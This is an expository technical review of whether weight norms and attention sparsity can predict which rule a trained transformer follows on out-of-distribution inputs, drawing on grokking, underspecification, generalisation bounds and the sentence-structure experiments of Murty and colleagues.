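# Whether weight norms and attention patterns predict how a trained model will generalise

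## Weight norms, attention patterns and the problem of predicting behaviour on new inputs

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights until the network gives the right answers on a collection of examples. These examples rarely determine what the network will do on all other inputs. Two networks can give the same answers on every training example, and on every new example of the same kind, but different answers on other kinds of input. Such networks follow different generalisation rules, meaning the input-output rules they follow on inputs where several rules that fit the training data give different answers.

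People who rely on a trained network would like to know what rule it has learned before they use it on unfamiliar inputs. One proposal is to predict its behaviour on new inputs from an indicator, a quantity computed from the weights or from the network's internal activity on familiar inputs. Two candidates that recur in the research are the weight norm, which is the overall size of the weights, and the attention pattern, which is how a language model distributes its processing over the words in its input.

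### Measuring weights and attention

Write the weights of a network as one long list, $w_1, \dots, w_N$. The weight norm, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_N^2}$$

A toy network with the two weights 3 and −4 has a norm of 5, the square root of 3² + (−4)². *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this the Frobenius norm when it is computed over the entries of a single weight matrix. T5-base, a language model from 2019, has 220 million weights, but its norm is a single number that many very different networks could share.

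Training can push the norm up or down. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured the norm at 104 saved stages of T5-base's training and found that it grew in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Weight decay counters this growth by shrinking the weights a little at each step. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, calculate its effect late in training, when the network already fits its examples and almost nothing except the decay acts on the size of the weights. From a starting norm $w_0$, the norm after time $t$ is about $w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the decay, so it halves every $0.69/\gamma$ units of time. The norm therefore partly reflects how long the training ran and how strong the decay was, which whoever trained the network already knows.

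Layer normalisation, a standard component, also makes weight norms harder to interpret. It rescales a layer's activations (the intermediate numbers the layer passes on) to a fixed size. If a layer feeds straight into this rescaling, multiplying its weights by ten makes its activations ten times as large, but the rescaling cancels the increase. The network's outputs therefore stay the same even though the weight norm has changed, a property theorists call scale invariance.

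Attention patterns come from the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them with many attention heads working side by side. For token $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every token $j$ that it may draw on, a key vector $k_j$. It turns the match between query and key into a weight:

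$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The head then outputs an average of a third set of vectors, the values, weighted by the $a_{ij}$. In a model that writes text from left to right, a mask hides later tokens, so the weights cover only the token itself and those before it. These weights sum to one and form the attention pattern for that token. The head computes them afresh for each input instead of storing them with the network's trained weights, so any indicator based on attention depends on which inputs the investigator uses.

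Entropy condenses a pattern into a single number for how spread out it is. For one token's pattern, the definition in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) amounts to

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

If a head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, with weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the entropy is $-4 \times 0.25 \ln 0.25 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the highest value possible for four tokens. If it puts nearly all of it on the first token, with weights (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is $-0.97 \ln 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17$. The entropy would be zero if all the weight were on one token.

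*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measures attention sparsity as the negative mean entropy of a model's attention patterns, so a higher value means attention falls on fewer tokens. Entropy does not depend on which tokens those are. A head that puts 0.97 of its attention on the first word can get the same score as one that puts 0.97 on the fourth, though the two may belong to networks with quite different rules.

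Weight norms and attention patterns are connected, since larger weights tend to push a head's scores further apart, which sharpens its attention. Merrill and colleagues proved that if all the weights grow without bound at the same rate, the network approaches saturation, the limit in which a head attends only to its top-scoring tokens.

### Two things called generalisation

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution generalisation. In-distribution generalisation is success on new examples from the same source as the training data. Machine learning researchers usually measure it by setting aside a random part of the data, training the network on the rest, and scoring it on the part set aside. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is success on examples that differ systematically from the training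 data. A network may score low on these examples because it consistently applies a different rule that also fits all the training data.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97, where numbers start again from zero after 96. They trained it on a random half of the equations in the table and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely improved until 100,000 steps and took nearly 1,000,000 to reach the same level. They named this late jump grokking. Because the held-out equations come from the same table, grokking is a delay in in-distribution generalisation, and an ordinary test set will reveal it if training continues for long enough.

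Murty and colleagues use the term "structural grokking" for a network's shift from a surface rule about word order to a rule that respects the structure of the sentence. The shift takes place over many further training steps after in-distribution accuracy has levelled off near its maximum. It shows up only in accuracy on out-of-distribution sentences, so an ordinary test set misses it. Many researchers stop training when in-distribution accuracy stops improving. Murty and colleagues point out that this can end a run before the shift has happened and leave a false impression of what the network could have learned.

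### Training data that fit two rules

To test which rule a network tends to learn, an experimenter needs training data that fit more than one. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used English yes-no questions, which linguists have long discussed in debates about how children learn grammar. English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as *does* or *don't*, to the front. A learner could infer that the verb to move is the first auxiliary in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. The main-clause rule is correct, but it requires some grasp of how the sentence is built, while the first-auxiliary rule requires only word order.

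Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, illustrate the design with the sentence "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." The first auxiliary is also the main-clause auxiliary, so both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The rules give different questions when a relative clause comes before the main verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

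- Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- Moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

The rules agree on every question in the training set. Questions on which they disagree appear only in the OOD test. In McCoy, Frank and Linzen's version, the training data does include statements with an early relative clause, but only in a side task where the network copies the statement unchanged. Training therefore exposes the network to the word order without showing which auxiliary should move.

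McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each answer because their networks often garbled the rest of the sentence. For most models, the first word was one of the two candidate auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a score of 0% means that a network moves the first auxiliary every time.

Networks of the same design can generalise differently depending on the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In one type of recurrent network (an older design that reads a sentence word by word), first-word accuracy ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds. Qin and colleagues trained transformers from 50 seeds on several mixtures of data, and all of them reached 100% accuracy in-distribution. On the out-of-distribution questions, accuracy kept oscillating in some runs and settled at either 100% or 0% in the others.

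McCoy, Min and Linzen's study of BERT, an earlier transformer language model, is some evidence that the split is not just an artefact of these data sets, which are small, artificial and deliberately ambiguous. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, a large collection of natural-language sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

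The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which shallow shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. A model that uses it will accept that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor."

| Accuracy across the 100 copies | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs (in-distribution) | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
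| HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut is wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| of these, with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so the copies that scored near zero were almost always applying the shortcut. Any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI pairs on average, and their MNLI results showed no sign of the difference on HANS. The copies behaved fairly alike in five of the six main categories of HANS. In the sixth, where they varied widely, even the best copy did only slightly better than chance.

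D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same kind of variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. A procedure that selects only for that performance picks arbitrarily among those models, even when one of them has the structure the user wants.

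### Why look inside, and what an indicator must do

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models on the new inputs. Their stress tests include scoring a model separately on subgroups, scoring it on deliberately shifted data, and checking how its output responds to specific changes in an input. Testing works very well for the question-formation networks. A handful of sentences with an early relative clause shows which rule a network learned, because the experimenters wrote both rules and know where they diverge. But a model in use will receive kinds of input that no one thought to include in a test set.

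In-distribution accuracy gives no way to choose among models that all score 100%. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also concludes that, without further assumptions, in-domain validation is not a reliable way to select models for out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. It warns that even a high OOD score may be accidental in an underspecified setting.

Two networks with the same architecture but different behaviour must have different weights, so the weights contain the information that distinguishes them. It is uncertain whether any simple summary of the weights preserves that information, but a result on the BERT copies is somewhat encouraging. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs and the copies that failed lie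 in separate basins of the loss landscape. Basins are regions of low training error with higher error between them.

Work on grokking suggested the weight norm as a possible predictor of generalisation. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of training examples their networks needed, compared with most other changes to training that they tried. Liu and colleagues then argued that networks that generalise cluster around one particular norm, while networks that only fit their training data mostly have larger norms. Both results concern in-distribution accuracy, so they don't directly show whether the norm predicts which rule a network will apply to out-of-distribution inputs. Vaswani and colleagues hoped when they introduced the transformer that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and Merrill and colleagues' link between growing weights and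 saturated attention gave a theoretical reason to study attention sparsity. Murty and colleagues tested weight norm and attention sparsity on structural grokking, and neither distinguished the network depths that generalised well from those that did not.

To be of use to someone who must judge a model, an indicator has to pass four tests:

1. It separates models that behave differently OOD. A quantity that climbs during training in every model alike may follow the progress of training closely and still carry no information about the rule.
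2. The investigator measures it before knowing the OOD result, and on in-distribution data only. A transformer offers so many heads, layers and thresholds to choose from that some measurement will match a known outcome by luck.
3. It adds to what in-distribution accuracy and the known training settings already reveal. If weight decay changes both the norm and the rule, the norm may forecast the rule only because it reflects the decay setting.
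4. It holds for models on which nobody tuned it, preferably including models with other training settings.

The last two can give opposite impressions of the same indicator, as *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) shows. In it, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string satisfied both or neither of two rules: the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and the brackets nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy, but they differed on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but did not nest properly.

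Li and colleagues then forecast which held-out models would follow the nesting rule. They scored each forecast by the probability that it ranks a random model that follows the rule above a random one that does not, so chance is 0.5. When they split the models at random, three training settings alone (depth, width and weight decay) scored 0.95, higher than two indicators based on attention, which scored 0.85 and 0.88. They next held out all the models that shared a given depth and weight decay, so that each forecast had to cover a combination not used to fit it. The training settings fell to 0.54, barely above chance, while the attention indicators scored 0.73 and 0.75.

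## What theory says norms and attention can reveal

Theory gives two reasons to expect the weight norm to carry information about what a network has learned. First, as a transformer's weights grow, it becomes more like a simpler kind of machine that can carry out fewer rules. Second, networks with small weights can represent fewer functions than networks with large ones, so they are less likely to fit their training data by luck. The two reasons imply opposite effects of weight growth, which makes the network simpler under the first and more complex under the second.

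### Growing weights and saturation

Merrill and colleagues define the saturated version of a network by multiplying all of its weights by a constant $c$ and letting $c$ grow without limit:

$$sf(x;\theta) = \lim_{c \to \infty} f(x; c\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights and $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output on input $x$. In the limit, smooth functions inside the network become step functions, and an attention head divides its attention equally among its top-scoring tokens.

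Their theorem assumes that training continues forever and that the weights approach $c(t)\,\theta'$, where $c(t)$ grows without bound and $\theta'$ is a fixed direction with no zero entries. Late in training, the network therefore computes nearly $f(x; c(t)\,\theta')$. By definition, the saturated network is the limit of this function as $c(t)$ grows, so the trained network's output on each input approaches the saturated output.

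The theorem therefore depends heavily on the assumption of uniform growth. The T5-base checkpoints provide some support for that assumption. The norm followed the same square-root trend in every layer, though it rose faster in later layers, and the direction of the weights barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. Small changes can still add up to a large one, so this doesn't show that the weights converged to a fixed direction. Strong weight decay stops the norm from growing, but in preliminary experiments Merrill and colleagues still found growth at the usual settings.

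They also measured how saturated real models are. They ran 100 sentences through each model and through a copy with its weights multiplied by 1,000, then compared the two sets of internal representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In the final layer, the language models T5 and XLNet scored at least 0.9, and RoBERTa scored 0.65. Untrained networks scored about 0, except T5. Small language models with 38 million weights reached 1.00.

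The claim that saturated networks have less capacity comes mainly from work on recurrent networks. With unlimited precision, a recurrent network can encode a stack, a memory that stores items in order and returns the most recent one first. A saturated LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, can only keep counters. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) explains how this limits the network. A counter can check that a string has some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s by adding one for each *a*, subtracting one for each *b*, and testing whether the result is zero. It can also check nested brackets of a single type. With two types, such as ( and [, the network has to store the order in which the brackets opened. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the length of the string, but the number of states a set of counters can be in grows only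 polynomially, so counters cannot distinguish all the possible orders in long strings.

The theory is less complete for transformers. Merrill and colleagues show that a saturated attention head can pick out the best-matching token or average over all tokens, and averaging lets the network count. They did not have a full account of what saturated transformers can compute.

Even a full account would only narrow down the rules a network might follow. For strings with one type of bracket, a counter can check that the opening and closing brackets are equal in number. It can also check that they nest properly, by rejecting any string in which the count falls below zero. These were the two candidate rules in Li and colleagues' bracket experiment, and saturation would not show which one a network follows.

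Saturation also differs from attention sparsity. In the small language models that reached full saturation, the number of tokens a head attended to clustered around two values, 1 and about 41. The average number of tokens available was also about 41, so the heads in the second cluster were attending to all of them. A fully saturated head has the highest possible entropy when all the tokens have the same attention score.

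### How norm-based bounds work

A generalisation bound is a theorem of the form

$$\text{error on new examples} \;\le\; \text{error on training examples} + C$$

that holds with high probability when the training examples are a random sample and the new examples come from the same source. The complexity term $C$ limits the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the two errors. In a norm-based bound, $C$ increases with some norm of the weights.

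Such a bound is based on counting the functions a learner can choose from. If there are only ten and the learner has enough examples, probably none of them will do well on the training data and badly on new data. If there are an enormous number, some will fit the training data by luck. A family of neural networks contains infinitely many functions, but many are nearly the same, so theorists look for a finite list such that every network in the family is within a small distance of some function on the list. The length of the shortest such list, called the covering number, replaces the count. Limiting the norm shortens the list because small weights limit how sharply the output can change.

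Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, compare bounds of this kind for transformers. In simplified form, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the gap is at most about $B/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples. For an earlier bound by Edelman and colleagues,

$$B = C_{2,1}\, C^{L} L^{3/2}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $C_{2,1}$ is a limit on one norm of the weight matrices, and $C$ is the most by which a layer can amplify a small change in its input. If $C$ is 2 and the network has 12 layers, $C^L$ is 4,096. Because the gap shrinks with the square root of $n$, it takes about 17 million times as many examples to make up for that factor. The problem goes away if $C$ is at most 1. The norms in these bounds also tend to grow with the width of the network.

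Sakai and Imaizumi reduce both problems by using the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. They add up the singular values raised to a power $p$ between 0 and 2. At $p = 2$ the sum is the squared L2 norm of the matrix, and at $p = 0$ it is the rank, the number of directions that the matrix does not map to zero. Their theorem allows $p$ to be chosen separately for each matrix after training. On a set of small BERT models, their complexity factor grew more slowly with depth and width than the one based on Edelman and colleagues' bound. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) makes a different improvement, giving bounds that depend on the norms of the parameters but not on the length of the input.

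Tighter bounds would not help much in predicting which rule a network follows. A bound is an upper limit, so a network with a larger bound may still generalise better than one with a smaller bound. The generalisation gap also compares error on the training data only with error on new data from the same distribution. The question-formation transformers that Qin and colleagues trained all had a gap of about zero, whichever rule they followed, so a perfect estimate of the gap would have given all of them the same score.

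These bounds give stronger guarantees when norms are small. But Merrill and colleagues cite work on simpler networks in which the norm grows as training approaches a wide-margin solution, where the boundary between classes lies far from the training examples. They think this partly explains why growing norms go along with better generalisation.

### Different norms, same function

The norm can also change while the network's behaviour stays exactly the same. Consider a network with two weights that computes

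$$f(x) = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x)$$

where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. With $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, the output is $6x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise. With $w_1 = 20$ and $w_2 = 0.3$, it is again $6x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise. The norms are $\sqrt{4 + 9} \approx 3.6$ and $\sqrt{400 + 0.09} \approx 20$. No test on any input, in-distribution or out-of-distribution, could tell the two networks apart.

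In general, multiplying $w_1$ by any positive number and dividing $w_2$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the norm for the function above can be anything from $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ upwards. Weight decay narrows this range in practice by pushing the weights towards the smallest norm that gives the same function. Norm comparisons are therefore more meaningful between networks trained for a long time with the same decay than between networks with different training histories.

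Layer normalisation gives a single layer the same kind of freedom through scale invariance, which means that scaling up the weights that feed into the normalisation leaves its output unchanged. In the simplified version that Merrill and colleagues analyse, layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides the resulting list by its length. The activations (1, 2, 6) have a mean of 3, which leaves (−2, −1, 3), and dividing by the length of 3.74 gives about (−0.53, −0.27, 0.80). If the weights become ten times as large, the activations become (10, 20, 60), but the mean rises to 30 and the length to 37.4, so the result is the same. This also complicates experiments that clamp the weight norm of networks with layer normalisation.

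Attention weights can also be rescaled in ways that leave the model's output unchanged. The score for a pair of tokens is the product of a query and a key, so doubling the weights that produce queries and halving those that produce keys leaves every score the same. Doubling both sets of weights makes the scores four times as large and changes the attention pattern.

### Sharper attention on the same token

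Suppose a head gives two tokens the scores 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the model's weights grow and multiply the scores by five, the attention weights become 0.993 and 0.007. The entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.04. Attention is now much sparser by the usual measure, but it still favours the same token.

Sharpening can still affect behaviour. If the first token has a value of 10 and the second a value of 0, the head's output rises from 7.3 to 9.93, and later layers may respond differently. But a rise in sparsity during training may show only that the query and key weights have grown. To learn which rule the head serves, an investigator also has to look at which tokens it attends to.

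### Why no bound works for every network

Rescaling is a problem for particular measures, and a better measure might avoid it. But Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a limit that applies to every measure computed only from the training set and the learned network. They took up the question after Jiang and colleagues benchmarked more than a dozen bounds and found that none was tight in every case.

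They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every combination of learning algorithm and data source. Their result covers the overparameterised setting, in which networks can fit so many different labellings that the training data leave much undecided. Specifically, the training set has at most $d/2$ examples, where $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the networks can label in every possible way (the VC dimension).

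The proof picks one of the $2^d$ labellings at random as the true one and compares two ways of learning it:

- A lucky algorithm has a built-in preference for the labelling that happens to be true, and outputs it. Its error is zero.
- A guessing algorithm outputs a random labelling from all those that fit the training set. It gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its error is about 1/4 or more.

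The training set and the learned network together don't reveal which algorithm was used. Given the training set, every labelling that fits it is equally likely to be the true one, so the lucky algorithm's output is also a random draw from the labellings that fit. The two algorithms therefore produce each pair of training set and network with the same probability. A bound computed from the pair must be the same in both cases, although the true error is zero in one and about 1/4 in the other. The best compromise is 1/8, which is off by about 1/8 in both cases. Gastpar and colleagues show that any estimate is off by about 1/8 or more at least about half the time in at least one of the two cases.

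For example, suppose a network has learned the labels of two pictures and calls two unseen ones "cat" and "dog." Its weight norm and attention patterns are the same whether those answers are right or wrong, because their correctness depends on what the unseen pictures show.

Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers bounds based on norms, including the sum of the squared L2 norms of all the layers, and bounds based on sharpness. They acknowledge that others may read its scope differently. The theorem also averages over all labellings, most of which are arbitrary, whereas labels in real data are usually related to the inputs. A norm might therefore predict generalisation well for networks trained in a standard way on natural data, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that makes no assumption about the data or the training.

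Knowing the learning algorithm helps only partly. In a second theorem, Gastpar and colleagues let the bound use a complete description of the algorithm, and prove that no such bound is tight for all data sources if the algorithm learns a rich enough set of functions well. Neither theorem applies to estimates from an ordinary held-out test set, because the test set supplies new labelled examples.

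### Bounds for a new kind of data

A bound on out-of-distribution error must also describe the shift between the training and test data. If the network and training data stay fixed, replacing one test set with another may still change the error from 0% to 100%.

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, include such a term. They divide the space of possible examples into $K$ cells and prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

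$$L_T \;\le\; \hat{L}_S + M d + 2\epsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K \ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

$L_T$ is the expected loss on the new (target) data, $\hat{L}_S$ is the loss on the training data, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The distance $d$ measures how differently the two kinds of data are spread over the cells. If 90% of the training examples and 50% of the target examples fall in one cell, and the rest of both fall in a second, then $d = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. The number $\epsilon$ is the most the loss can differ between a training example and any other point in its cell.

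The bound does not help predict how a network will generalise on the question-formation task, however the cells are drawn. All of the OOD questions and none of the training questions have a relative clause before the main verb. If the two kinds of question fall in separate cells, $d$ is 2 and the bound is useless because it exceeds the largest possible loss. If they share a cell, $d$ can be zero, but $\epsilon$ is large for a network that moves the first auxiliary, because that network is right on the training questions and wrong on the OOD ones. Knowing $\epsilon$ therefore requires already knowing which rule the network follows.

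Zou and colleagues propose to estimate $\epsilon$ from the training data by way of sharpness, which they define as

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \cdot \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The second factor, the trace of the Hessian matrix, adds up how strongly the training loss curves as each weight changes. Multiplying it by the squared norm cancels the effect of rescaling in the two-weight network. With input $x = 1$, half the squared error as the loss, and only $w_2$ trainable, the curvature is $w_1^2$, which is 4 for the weights (2, 3) and 400 for the weights (20, 0.3). The squared norm of $w_2$ is 9 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so the sharpness is 36 in both.

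The proof that low sharpness implies a small $\epsilon$ applies only to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training changes only the output weights. It also requires that the loss vary smoothly with the input inside each cell, and that the worst training example in the cell lie near a point where the loss is lowest. These conditions suit an image rotated by a few degrees much better than a sentence with reordered clauses.

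In the experiment that accompanies the theorem, Zou and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits rotated to five of six angles and tested them on the sixth, using four training methods and six seeds for each. Networks with lower sharpness were more accurate at the new angle. Their combined plot covers test angles of 15° to 60°, which lie between angles in the training data, so the shift is fairly mild.

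Longer inputs are a shift that theorists can describe exactly, and there the weight norm does appear in an OOD guarantee. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study idealised one-layer transformers that can read inputs of any length. Let $f$ be the learned network and $g$ the true rule, written as a transformer of the same kind. If they agree to within $\epsilon$ on every input of up to $N$ tokens, they agree to within a constant multiple of $\epsilon$ on inputs of every length, provided $N$ is of the order of

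$$\max\left\{\,2^{p/\gamma},\;\; \frac{L^2 \Delta^7 |\Sigma|^6 \tau^2}{\epsilon^2}\right\}$$

In this formula, $L$ combines the weight norms of $f$ and $g$, $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens, and $\Delta$ and $\tau$ describe how the transformers use position. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between two unequal attention scores for the same token. With 8 bits of precision, the first term is 16 for a margin of 2 and 65,536 for a margin of 0.5.

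Growing weights raise $L$ but can also widen the margin $\gamma$, which has the opposite effect on the formula. Nobody can evaluate the formula from the trained network alone, because both $L$ and $\gamma$ also depend on the true rule. Agreement on every short input is also a much stronger condition than a high test score.

Under different assumptions, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives a guarantee that does not depend on the size of the weights. It covers transformers that round every number to a fixed finite set and have no information about position other than the order of processing. If two such networks agree on all strings up to a threshold length, they agree on all strings. The threshold depends on the number of layers, the width, the precision and the number of different tokens. The paper extends the result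 to random samples of training strings, but if those strings are shorter than the threshold, the theorem gives no assurance about longer ones, however many examples there are.

### Many attention patterns for one task

Transformers can solve the same task with different attention patterns, as *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows for nested brackets of several types. The task is to predict the next bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The intuitive solution resembles a stack, with a head that attends to the most recent unclosed bracket.

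Wen and colleagues prove that two-layer transformers do not need this pattern. They assume a first layer that passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under some further technical conditions, the second layer can predict perfectly at every length if and only if it satisfies a balance condition, which requires the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket to cancel out.

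Balance is necessary because inserting matched pairs such as "( )" into a string, however many, doesn't change the correct prediction, which depends only on the brackets that are still open. If each pair leaves a small remainder in the attention output, the remainders add up until they outweigh the information about the open brackets, and the prediction fails.

Many attention patterns meet the condition, including a uniform one. A uniform head outputs the average of the value vectors of all tokens so far. If matched brackets have opposite value vectors, they cancel out, and the average describes only the brackets that are still open. Later parts of the network can compute the answer from this average. Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform, trained the rest of the network and obtained over 99% accuracy. Uniform attention has the lowest possible sparsity, so a network can follow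 the correct rule on this task without sparse attention.

Ordinary training also produces a variety of patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy in-distribution, but most did not learn a stack-like pattern. For 40 random seeds, they measured the squared difference between the attention patterns of pairs of networks on the same string. The average was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the network received information about position, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The average dropped to 0.24 when they imposed a first layer of the kind assumed in the theorem, so the variation depends a good deal on the architecture.

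In the same experiments, the degree to which a network violated the balance condition did track its OOD behaviour. Wen and colleagues tested networks with the imposed first layer on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and those that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate. Penalising networks during training for changing their prediction when matched brackets were added before the string reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The measure of balance comes from an analysis of what this task requires. It combines attention scores with value vectors, so it cannot be calculated from the entropy of the attention pattern.

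Wen and colleagues prove a similar result about weights. For any weight matrix in a large transformer with random weights, there are, with high probability, two ways to set some of the transformer's weights to zero so that the resulting networks contain an identical copy of that matrix but approximate two different smaller transformers. The matrix's norm is therefore the same in both networks. These networks are specially constructed, and the problem may be less severe in trained ones.

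### All the weights or one number

A network's architecture and weights determine its output on every input, so anyone who has both can run the network on an unfamiliar input and see the result. The weight norm keeps very little of this information. In the two-weight network, changing $w_2$ from 3 to −3 reverses the sign of every nonzero output but leaves the norm at 3.6. Mean attention entropy has the same defect because it omits which tokens receive the attention.

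A network's behaviour can be hard to describe in general even when all its weights are known. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) study idealised transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the input gets longer. They prove that when these transformers have two or more layers, no algorithm can always determine whether two of them accept the same strings. An algorithm can decide this for transformers with fixed precision, as on real hardware, but the shortest string that one accepts and the other rejects can be exponentially long in the size of their description.

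A single number could still be a useful indicator of how a model will generalise. Training produces only a small fraction of the mathematically possible networks, and within that fraction a norm or a measure of sparsity might correlate with one rule more than another. Experiments on trained networks are needed to find out whether it does.

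## Sentence-structure experiments: the direct test of norms and sparse attention

In their work on structural grokking, Murty and colleagues tested whether weight norm and attention sparsity predict which rule a transformer will follow on out-of-distribution inputs. Neither did, but tree-structuredness was more successful. It measures how closely a network that combines words along a binary tree could reproduce the transformer's computation.

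### Three tasks at several depths

The networks were language models, trained from scratch to predict each token from the ones before it. There were three tasks:

- In question formation, the surface rule moves the first auxiliary and the hierarchical rule moves the main-clause auxiliary.
- In tense inflection, it turns a past-tense sentence into the present tense. Take "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled," an example from Qin and colleagues. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject and gives "smiles." The surface rule makes it agree with the nearest noun and gives "smile." In the training sentences the two nouns are both singular or both plural, so the rules give the same verb.
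- In the nested-bracket task, it predicts the next bracket in a string. The OOD strings have nesting patterns that do not occur in training.

Murty and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 10 layers, with ten random seeds at each depth, for 300,000 to 400,000 steps, which was long enough for structural grokking to appear. The share of seeds whose OOD accuracy passed 80% was highest at intermediate depths and lower for very shallow and very deep networks. Later studies that follow their settings use six layers for question formation and four for tense inflection.

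Shallow networks may do poorly because they have too few layers to compute intermediate steps. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) compares one-layer and two-layer transformers on the same artificial grammars. When the networks learned a grammar in stages, the two-layer network reached the lowest achievable loss, while the one-layer network stalled above it. On sparser grammars, depth made almost no difference. These results concern loss, not which rule a network learns, and they do not explain why very deep networks fail.

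### Norm and sparsity rose in every network

Murty and colleagues computed the indicators every 3,000 updates. They normalised the L2 norm by the number of layers to compare networks of different depths. They measured attention sparsity and tree-structuredness on 10,000 training examples. None of the indicators required OOD data.

Weight norms and attention sparsity rose in every network, whether or not it went on to generalise hierarchically, so a rise during training doesn't indicate which rule a network learns. The final levels didn't predict the rule either. The shallow networks ended with the largest norms and the sparsest attention, yet they never generalised hierarchically.

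The two failures are not independent evidence, because larger weights tend to sharpen attention. Some intermediate norm could still be best, as Liu and colleagues proposed for grokking. Testing that idea would require comparing models of the same depth trained from different seeds, because depth affects the norm.

Comparisons across depths also depend on how the norm is scaled for depth. Suppose every layer has a norm of 10. The total L2 norm is $\sqrt{2 \times 10^2} \approx 14.1$ for two layers and $\sqrt{10 \times 10^2} \approx 31.6$ for ten. Dividing each total by the number of layers gives 7.1 and 3.2, so the shallow network appears to have larger weights even though every layer has the same norm. Averaging the per-layer norms gives 10 for both networks.

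### How to compute tree-structuredness

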